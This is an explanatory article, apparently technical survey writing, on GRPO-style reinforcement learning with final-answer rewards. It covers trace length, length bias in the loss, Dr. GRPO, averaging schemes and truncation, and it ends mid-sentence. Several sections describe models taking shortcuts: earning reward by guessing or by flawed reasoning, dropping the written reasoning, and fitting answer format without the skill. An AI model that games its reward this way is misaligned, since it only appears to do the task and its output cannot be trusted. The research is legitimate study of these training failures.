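# Shortcut reasoning in reinforcement learning on final answers: shrinking reasoning traces, overfitting to format, and the effect of constraints

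## Final-answer rewards, group-relative training and the reasoning trace

In reinforcement learning on final answers, a developer gives a language model a question with a known answer, lets it write several attempts, checks only the answer at the end of each, and adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as the standard way to get models to reason at length in writing before they answer.

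A reward based only on the final answer doesn't check the written reasoning. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at the problems or by finding a shortcut, which earns the reward without the intended reasoning and fails when conditions change. In some training runs, the written reasoning shrinks until almost nothing remains. In others, the model learns the form of the expected answers instead of the skill. Neither outcome is inevitable, and in many runs the written reasoning gets longer. Most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

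### The trace and the reward

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its completion is everything it writes in response to a prompt, and the completion length is the number of tokens in it, which training logs usually give as an average per training step. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the part of the completion before the final answer. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, defines reasoning in language models as producing intermediate steps before a final answer. This definition describes the visible text and leaves open whether the steps contribute to the answer.

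The reasoning trace is often marked off from the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, and prompted it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) prints the full prompt.

A program then scores the completion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, divides answer checking into extracting the final answer, normalising it and testing it against a reference. For a maths problem, the program might find the number in a box, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the submission against tests. This score is the final-answer reward. Researchers call it verifiable because it needs no human opinion, and they call the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

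Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work, that they rewarded correct final answers and placed no constraints on the reasoning process, because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit exploration. They also avoided learned reward models, having seen that models learn to exploit them during training. They added a format reward, weighted equally with accuracy, for enclosing the reasoning in tags, but neither reward assessed the quality of the reasoning.

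### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the average score of several completions to the same question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO therefore often needs far more samples per prompt, since a completion's value depends entirely on how its score compares with the others. DeepSeekMath's training used 64 completions per question, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's used 16.

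A step begins with a question $q$. The model writes a group of $G$ completions, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and the checker gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each completion then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, so as to increase this objective:

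$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad D_{i,t}=v_{i,t}-\log v_{i,t}-1$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training questions and the groups sampled for them, and $J_i$ is what completion $i$ contributes. Completion $i$ has $|o_i|$ tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it. Each $\pi$ is a version of the model and gives the probability of a token in its context. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, the copy that generated the group is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the one that training started from.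 The ratio $v_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the token, divided by the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives it. The developer chooses the constants $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages over the tokens of a completion, which has side effects on length.

The ratio $w_{i,t}$ starts at 1 and rises as the update makes a token more likely. Clipping limits how far one batch can move it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, which matches the limits in Raschka's illustration, a token in a good completion stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad completion stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. DeepSeekMath was trained with a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which permits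 nearly any change in the ratio.

The last term is the KL penalty, in which $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The estimate is zero where the model and the reference agree on a token's probability and positive where they differ. The penalty's weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath's training and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The R1-Zero team also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold that model very close to its starting point. Several recent maths systems omit the term, according to Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*.

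In a group of eight completions with two correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$, dividing by $G$ as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. (Dividing by $G-1$ gives 0.463 and slightly smaller advantages.) Each correct completion gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update raises the probability of every token in the two correct completions and lowers the probability of every token in the other six.

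Rare outcomes weigh most. With seven correct out of eight, the seven get only +0.38 apiece while the lone failure gets −2.65.

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe built on GRPO, filters out both kinds of question and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with questions that have mixed results. Without such a filter, the KL penalty can become the main influence on the model's updates, according to Manning's chapter.

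An extra reward can affect training more than its size suggests. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but one completion lacks the required tags and so misses a format reward of 0.5. The rewards are now seven 1.5s and a single 1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so the advantages are again +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if that completion had got the answer wrong. Once a model reliably answers the training questions correctly, small extra rewards can determine the whole direction of training.

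### The same advantage for every token

In the formula $\hat{A}_i$ has no index $t$. DeepSeekMath's standard version of the algorithm gives all tokens of a completion the same advantage, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes the same uniform assignment. (DeepSeekMath also tries a variant that scores each reasoning step, but that requires a model to judge the steps.)

The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not distinguish sound reasoning from luck. Suppose that one of the two correct completions in the example contains four hundred tokens of sound working, and the other contains one sentence of filler and a lucky guess. Every token in both gets an advantage of +1.73. If one of the six wrong completions uses a good method but makes an arithmetic error in the last line, every token in it gets −0.58.

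Models often reach correct answers by luck or faulty reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used the language model Qwen3-32B to check three models' correct-answer completions on a set of maths problems, and found invalid reasoning in 20 to 40 per cent of them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at about 30 per cent. These figures depend on the model used as judge, and Ding and colleagues found that several other judge models gave too much weight to minor faults such as unsimplified fractions.

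There is a serious argument that final-answer rewards favour good reasoning anyway. Wen and colleagues suppose that a completion with a correct and complete trace reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and one with a faulty or incomplete trace with probability $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the one above). If a share $p$ of completions has a correct trace, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantage of the correct traces is

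$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha>\beta$. Good reasoning wins on average because it works more often.

The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters most. Suppose half the completions have correct traces and $\alpha=0.9$. If bad traces reach the right answer a tenth of the time ($\beta=0.1$), correct ones get an average advantage of 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, where a bare guess is right half the time ($\beta=0.5$), the advantage drops to 0.44. When guessing works as well as reasoning, the advantage is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

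Wen and colleagues' measurements support the optimistic reading for maths. They counted a success only when a judge model accepted both the trace and the answer, and found that a 32-billion-parameter model improved on its base model by that standard. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' findings. If 30 per cent of a growing number of correct completions is flawed, the number of sound ones is growing too, even though training isn't reducing the flawed share. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on questions that combine images and text. Training on final answers raised accuracy but left unchanged the measure that also requires the trace to support the answer, because correct answers with inconsistent traces became much more frequent.

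### Growth, shrinkage and recovery

In an early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces lengthened steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, while its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model increasingly checked earlier steps and explored alternatives. DeepSeek attributed the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, but the training settings also contributed. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both trace length and performance jumped.

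Reasoning traces often grew longer in smaller models too. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on school and competition maths, and completions grew longer in all but one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek-Math-7B's completions grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations. In a baseline run in *Re²* (2026), traces also lengthened steadily, with more self-reflection and error correction, though the wrong traces were noticeably longer than the right ones.

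In other runs, completions shrank instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that completions under plain GRPO held steady for a while and then decayed to nearly zero length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) saw completions both shrink and grow with a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Their length collapsed when the model was trained on a broad set of picture-based questions, and grew when the researchers added maths problems that need more complex reasoning. Changing only the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, could also reverse the trend in length.

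In some runs, output length falls and then recovers. Under GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter models in *GeometryZero* (2025) wrote more at first, then less, then more again, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output length did not recover after falling. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) shows a smaller drop, from 3,100 tokens to 2,850, and then a return to between 3,100 and 3,200. An early fall in length is therefore weak evidence about the length at the end of the run.

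### What a falling length can mean

The reasoning trace shortens in the same way whether the model repeats itself less, leaves some of its reasoning unwritten, or stops doing some of it.

Less repetition is harmless and usually welcome. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* attributes its dip in length to the removal of redundancy. Base models often fail to stop when they have finished, and some of what they write is not reasoning: Zeng and colleagues found that the long completions of Mistral-7B-v0.1 were gibberish in mixed languages. A length cap also trains the model to run past the limit less often, because a completion cut off before its answer cannot reliably earn a reward. In *PAEC* (2026), the cap was 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of completions reached it at the start of training.

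It is harder to establish that a model still does reasoning it no longer writes down. A model does a lot of computation to produce each token, so with practice it might learn to do internally some steps it used to write out. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. Across maths, code and commonsense questions, they saw traces lengthen and then shrink while accuracy held, and the trained models stayed accurate even with reasoning switched off. They compare this change to a person mastering a skill.

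Their other results do not fit the comparison well. Accuracy on benchmarks they had not trained on fell as soon as the traces began to shrink, and kept falling as they got shorter. We would not expect someone who had mastered a skill to get worse at related ones, but a model that had found a shortcut might. Two of their three training sets also used multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick up cues to the answer without solving the problem. Singh and colleagues concede that short traces do not guarantee internalisation in a human-like sense. There is also a limit to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measured what models can do without a written trace, attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning.

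A model takes a shortcut in the strict sense when it stops reasoning. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives a clear example, in which the model had to assign subjective labels. Guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning, and after about 70 training steps the length of the reasoning trace fell sharply towards zero.

Within a single training run, shortening the reasoning trace can go from harmless to harmful without any abrupt change in the length curve. *AdaptR1* (2026) trains a model to skip thinking where it can, here on questions that require combining several facts. Between steps 20 and 80, the trace shrank from about 120 tokens to 80, while the score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 to above 0.6. After step 90, the trace shrank further, to about 60 tokens, and the score dropped to 0.45.

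### Levels of held-out testing

Researchers find out which change has taken place by testing the model on something it wasn't trained on. How much they learn depends on how much the test differs from the training data.

The test closest to the training data uses new questions of the same kind. A team trains a model on the training problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder, competition-style problems), then tests it on the test problems from the same sets. DeepSeekMath treats both sets as in-domain for this reason. A shortcut will often still work on such a test because the new questions share the quirks of the old ones.

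A new topic changes the subject, say from algebra to geometry, but keeps the kind of question. A new format keeps the subject but changes the form of the answer, say from multiple choice to fill-in-the-blank. Format can affect scores considerably. DeepSeekMath's benchmarks include two sets of maths questions from China's college entrance exam, and a 7-billion-parameter coding model without additional maths training scored 5.9 per cent on the fill-in set and 21.1 per cent on the multiple-choice set. The questions also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but blind guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, which could account for the higher multiple-choice score.

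Singh and colleagues tested transfer to entirely different tasks by training on one of maths, code or commonsense and testing on the other two. Such transfer does happen. Raschka describes a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on 5,000 synthetic logic puzzles and then did well in maths competitions.

Published tests often mix the levels. Zeng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH and report good generalisation to AIME, IFEval and GPQA-Diamond. AIME problems are of the same broad kind as the training problems but much harder. IFEval is a different task, which measures how well a model follows instructions. GPQA-Diamond changes both the topic, to graduate-level science, and the format, to multiple choice, so if the score had fallen, it would have been unclear which change caused the drop.

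## How the training loss weighs long and short answers

A model's answers can get longer or shorter during training even when the reward depends only on correctness. One reason is that GRPO divides each completion's contribution to the loss by its length.

### Dividing by length

Consider a group of four completions to the same question. Two are correct, with 100 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, also with 100 and 400 tokens. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct completions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Dividing by length then gives each token this weight:

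| Completion | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 |

Each token of the short answer gets four times as strong a push as a token of the long one, upwards if both answers are correct and downwards if both are wrong. Training therefore favours brevity among correct answers and length among wrong ones.

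The two effects can cancel. Suppose the first token decides whether an answer will be short or long. The first token of the short answers gets +0.01 once and −0.01 once, and the first token of the long answers gets +0.0025 and −0.0025, so the balance between short and long answers does not change.

The bias matters once the outcome is settled. If the model has made a mistake it won't recover from, the penalty per token is −0.01 if it stops soon and only −0.0025 if it rambles on, so training shifts it towards rambling. If the model has already found the right answer, the reward per token is +0.01 if it finishes promptly and +0.0025 if it does another round of checking, so training shifts it towards finishing.

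### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, described this bias. They argued that it may account for part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces, which many researchers had read as a sign of developing reasoning skill. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. A completion then contributes

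$$J_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(w_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big),\qquad \tilde{A}_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

where $C$ is a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. They also leave out the KL penalty. With $C=1{,}000$, every token in the example gets either +0.0005 or −0.0005, whatever the length of its completion.

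A long completion now has four times the total weight of a short one, as the standard theory of policy gradients requires. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the gradient of the expected reward multiplies that sum by the advantage, without averaging over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

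To test the correction, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers got longer in both runs as the reward rose. When the reward's growth slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the increase in length. On the test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's. The researchers saw a similar contrast with Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on maths, where the longer answers under GRPO could have been mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning.

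The length comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. Answers also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the bias cannot fully explain the longer traces.

The correction seems to matter less for accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests several versions of the formula on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, against 52.6 per cent for the standard formula. That gap is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs, and the runs lasted only 80 steps. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on only correct answers with training on only wrong answers, so that dividing by length pushes in only one direction in each case. The accuracy trends stayed the same without the division.

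The bias could do more harm in tasks where each additional item takes more tokens. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and dividing by length gave them more weight, which pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The developers therefore replaced the length divisor with Dr. GRPO's constant.

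### The objection from the numerator

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that this account leaves out the numerator. A longer completion has more terms in its sum, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. In the example, 100 tokens weighted 0.01 each and 400 tokens weighted 0.0025 each both add up to 1, so the long and short completions have equal weight overall.

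The bias remains even though the sums are right, because a model generates text one token at a time. The choice between stopping and continuing is a single token, and that token still has four times as much weight in the short completion.

Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. Their theorem on what they call GRPO's prolixity concerns the stop token, $\tau$, which ends a completion. It has two parts:

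- If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of $\tau$ reduces the loss, which encourages longer answers.
- If the advantage is positive, raising the probability of $\tau$ reduces the loss, which encourages the model to stop there.

The proof fixes every token before the last and asks how the loss depends on the final one. For a completion of $T$ tokens with a positive advantage, the stop token contributes

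$$-\frac{\hat{A}}{T}\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tau)},\ 1+\varepsilon\right)$$

to the loss, which is the negative of the GRPO objective. Raising $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ makes this term more negative until clipping takes effect. With a negative advantage the sign flips, and lowering $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ helps until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$.

The theorem holds the earlier tokens fixed, so it gives only the direction in which training changes the probability of the stop token. The net effect on length could differ, because a wrong answer of 400 tokens also contains 399 points at which the model continued, and the negative advantage lowers the probability of continuing there too. The theorem doesn't depend on the division by length, so the same effect on the stop token exists under Dr. GRPO.

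A second theorem compares two correct completions, a short one of length $T_S$ and a long one of length $T_L$, with the same positive advantage. Assuming clipping affects neither first token, the short completion's first token gets the larger gradient exactly when

$$\rho_S f_S>\frac{T_S}{T_L}\,\tilde{\kappa}\,\rho_L f_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and $f$ measures how strongly the model's output scores respond to that token. The positive number $\tilde{\kappa}$ depends on the network's internal sensitivities. If the two first tokens are equally likely and have the same ratio, the condition reduces to $\tilde{\kappa}<T_L/T_S$, so for answers of 100 and 400 tokens, $\tilde{\kappa}$ must be below 4. The proof doesn't guarantee this, but Fatemi and colleagues argue from their experiments that $\tilde{\kappa}$ has little effect in practice.

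The ratio $T_S/T_L$ comes from the division by length that Liu, Chen and colleagues criticised. For two correct answers, they and Fatemi and colleagues therefore disagree mostly about how to describe the effect. Both groups say that correct answers push the model towards shorter responses and wrong answers towards longer ones. As a remedy, Liu, Chen and colleagues change the formula, while Fatemi and colleagues train first on hard problems and then on ones the model can sometimes solve.

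### What happens as success rates rise

If training on wrong answers makes a model's responses longer and training on correct ones makes them shorter, the responses should grow while the model mostly fails and shrink as it starts to succeed. Fatemi and colleagues found this pattern in small experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The study's first experiment used PPO on four olympiad problems that the model never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. Answers grew longer as the loss fell, even though there were no correct answers to reinforce. The study explains this by showing that, under PPO's usual settings, the average loss per token is roughly proportional to $-R/T$, where $R$ is the final reward minus the model's prediction of it and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. When $R$ is negative, a longer answer therefore has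 a lower average loss.

The model was then trained on three sets of four AIME problems. Its average accuracy on the sets was initially 16, 25 and 37.5 per cent. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and answers got shorter on all three sets.

PPO training on just eight MATH problems cut the average answer across four benchmarks from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent. Accuracy rose only on multiple-choice science questions, from 40.6 to 53.1 per cent, and fell by between one and three points on each of the three maths benchmarks. The researchers had picked checkpoints for short answers with reasonable accuracy, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect of the training.

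The prediction is less straightforward under GRPO because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. A higher success rate therefore doesn't by itself give correct answers more total weight. If seven of eight answers are correct, the one failure weighs as much as the seven successes together. Liu, Yin and colleagues, whose work on length-unbiased training appeared earlier, expect high accuracy to shorten answers and low accuracy to lengthen them. But they add that the correct and incorrect sides are generally balanced in a GRPO step, so the effect is small.

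Average length can still fall simply because accuracy rises, since wrong answers tend to be longer. On a set of 500 MATH problems, Fatemi and colleagues measured an average of 3,518 tokens for the distilled model's correct answers and 11,519 for its wrong ones. If accuracy rose from 60 to 90 per cent, the overall average would drop from about 6,700 tokens to 4,300, even if correct and wrong answers each kept the same average length.

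Clipping can also upset this balance. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO, clips whole completions instead of single tokens, and so discards far more tokens. With the clipping limits that Liu, Yin and colleagues used, it discarded more wrong completions than correct ones. The correct ones then dominated the update and pushed the model toward shorter answers. This is how they explain the earlier result that GSPO shortened a vision-language model's answers while GRPO lengthened them.

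Multiplying each completion's loss by its length cured the collapse. The cured version scored up to 0.5 per cent higher than GSPO on a benchmark of picture-based maths, and up to 1.6 per cent higher than GRPO. The short answers seem to have cost little there. (The reward in these runs included a format term and a penalty for approaching the length limit, so correctness was not the only influence.)

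### Collapse on impossible and easy problems

Fatemi and colleagues also tested GRPO when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, so that only the KL penalty acts on the model.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the distilled model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve. The reward stayed at zero, and the model's outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. PPO, by contrast, had lengthened answers on unsolvable problems. They suggest that short outputs incur a smaller KL penalty than long ones.

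That explanation is incomplete. The penalty is zero when the model matches its reference, so the penalty alone would not push a model that starts out writing thousands of tokens toward shorter answers. Something else must have moved it away from the reference first. The plot of this run also tracks the shortest output, so the typical answer may have shrunk less.

On eight easy MATH problems, GRPO improved accuracy until the model solved all of them. The advantages then vanished, the KL penalty dominated the loss, and progress stalled. In a separate run on eight of the hardest MATH problems, answers got shorter during the first half of training with no loss of accuracy on the test sets. After that, both length and accuracy fluctuated.

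Collapse is far more likely with such tiny training sets than in ordinary training, where most batches contain some questions with mixed results. Either DAPO's filter or dropping the KL penalty would remove both cases. The experiments are mainly a warning about training that continues after the model has mastered its questions.

### When one token selects the length

The effect of dividing by length is clearest in models that use their first token to choose between short and long reasoning. In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) taught the same distilled model to begin every completion with one of two control tokens, one for a brief answer and one for extended reasoning. Reinforcement learning was then meant to teach it which token to use for each question.

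For a completion with one control token and $T$ response tokens, standard GRPO averages over all $T+1$:

$$\frac{1}{T+1}L_0+\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t$$

The control token contributes one term, $L_0$, among hundreds or thousands, so the choice of mode has little weight compared with the content of the answer. The longer the completion, the less weight it has. On 500 MATH problems, the distilled model averaged 5,675 tokens and a model trained for brief solutions averaged 721. At those lengths, the control token for long reasoning would get updates about an eighth as strong as the one for short answers.

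Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 completions per update used extended reasoning. The model gave short answers to easy and hard questions alike.

Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token a constant weight of 1/1,000 and averaging the response tokens separately. The share of long completions rose at first because they were more accurate, then fell as the short answers improved. The final model used long reasoning on every AIME problem, about half of the MATH problems and 13 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

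The reward depended slightly on length, since a correct long answer earned a little less than a correct short one. That difference alone can't explain the collapse, because the corrected run used the same reward. Unequal weights don't fully explain it either, because a failed short answer also lowers the probability of its own control token at full weight, which should favor the long mode. Fang and colleagues describe the problem as an excessive preference for either mode, so the weighting may make the choice unstable without determining which mode dominates.

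### Averaging over tokens or completions

Standard GRPO uses sequence averaging, which averages the loss over the tokens in each completion and then over the completions. DAPO uses token averaging, which averages the loss over all the tokens in the group, so each token has the same weight. Dr. GRPO is similar to token averaging but divides by a constant instead of the number of tokens in the group.

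*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that token averaging and sequence averaging each introduce a different bias. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong answers of 400 tokens each. Under token averaging, each of the 1,000 tokens has a weight of 0.001, so the correct answers have a total weight of 0.2 and the wrong answers 0.8. The wrong answers dominate the update only because they are longer. Sequence averaging gives the correct and wrong answers equal total weight, but each token in a long answer counts for less.

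Their alternative averages the tokens of the correct and wrong answers separately, then weights each average by the number of completions in that group. They compared the three methods on two models and two sets of maths problems, keeping the rest of the training the same. The table gives average accuracy on six maths and coding benchmarks, in per cent, first at its peak and then at the end of training.

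| Model and training set | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, which they attribute to answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes sequence averaging work less well. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger difference in length between correct and wrong answers, which makes token averaging work less well.

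The explanation is plausible, but the results are inconsistent. On DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with a higher score under sequence averaging, contrary to the rule. Many of the gaps are around a point or less, and Huang and colleagues describe the training as volatile. The firmest result is that Qwen3-1.7B lost more accuracy late in training under token averaging than under the balanced method.

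*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends sequence averaging when answers get longer without getting better, on the grounds that token averaging rewards length regardless of correctness. Liu, Chen and colleagues instead blame sequence averaging for this problem. Long answers do have more weight under token averaging, but a long wrong answer also gets a larger total penalty, so it doesn't follow that token averaging rewards length itself.

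*EviRover* (2026) makes a stronger case against token averaging, similar to that of Huang and colleagues. Advantages sum to zero across a group, and token averaging upsets that balance whenever length and correctness are correlated. According to *VL Norm* (2025), the variance of a completion's gradient also grows in proportion to its length, so giving long completions their full weight makes updates noisier.

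Models trained with token averaging can still give very long answers that bring little benefit. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base without a length penalty. The model averaged more than 12,000 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME and scored 19.5 per cent. The best run with a length penalty averaged about 6,600 tokens and scored 24.7 per cent.

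### A window too short for the answer

A limit on completion length can also shorten reasoning, but it acts through the reward rather than the loss formula. A completion cut off before its answer gets no reward, so training rewards only correct answers given within the limit.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*. They took DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already undergone reinforcement learning with limits rising from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, and trained it further with plain GRPO, a correctness-only reward and a 4,000-token limit.

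Answer length fell sharply at first. By the selected checkpoint, the average answer on five maths benchmarks had shrunk by 26 per cent, from 5,118 tokens to 3,775, and accuracy had risen from 52.4 to 53.6 per cent. Later in training, accuracy fluctuated and gradually declined while answers continued to shrink.

There is some reason to doubt the small rise in accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its results on the 2024 AIME, which is also one of the five benchmarks and showed the largest gain. Without that benchmark, the average rises only from 57.0 to 57.3 per cent. They also capped test answers at 8,000 tokens, which handicaps a starting model that had learned to use up to 24,000.

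After training on maths, the model's average accuracy on three general reasoning benchmarks fell slightly, from 37.4 to 36.6 per cent, while its answers became 43 per cent shorter. Nearly all of the loss came from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where accuracy fell from 35.7 to 32.5 per cent. Answers also shortened most on this test, from 4,860 tokens to 1,515.

Wang and colleagues blame the instability on correct reasoning that hit the length limit before it finished. To estimate how common this was, they took completions that the starting model had written with an 8,000-token limit, cut them at 4,000 tokens and checked them again. About 29 per cent of the originally correct completions failed, and most had lost only the boxed answer or the last few steps.

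This figure is a share of the correct answers. The share of zero-reward completions that would have been correct without the cut also depends on how often the model was right before it. If half of its completions were correct before the cut, about 14 or 15 in every 100 would become failures, alongside the 50 that were already wrong, so a little over a fifth of the zeros would come from the limit. That share would change during training as the model learned to finish sooner.

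Wang and colleagues tried to protect the sound steps in failed completions by setting the advantage to zero for the model's most confident steps. They also set it to zero for the least confident steps in correct completions. Average maths accuracy reached 54.5 per cent with 3,407 tokens, and accuracy on the other subjects rose to 38.3 per cent. Without the protection for failed completions, maths accuracy was 53.9 per cent at nearly the same length. The difference fits their explanation, but it is small and comes from a single base model.

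## Dropping the reasoning when the reward does not need it

The loss formula and the length limit can shorten answers on any task. A model may also stop reasoning because it earns just as much reward without it. Whether reasoning increases the reward depends on the task and on which outputs earn reward.

Suppose a model can either reason first or answer directly. Its accuracy is $a_1$ with reasoning and $a_0$ without, and its output breaks the required format with probability $f_1$ or $f_0$. A correct answer earns $\Delta_c$ more than a wrong one, and a valid format earns $\Delta_f$ more than a broken one. Reasoning then has the higher average reward exactly when

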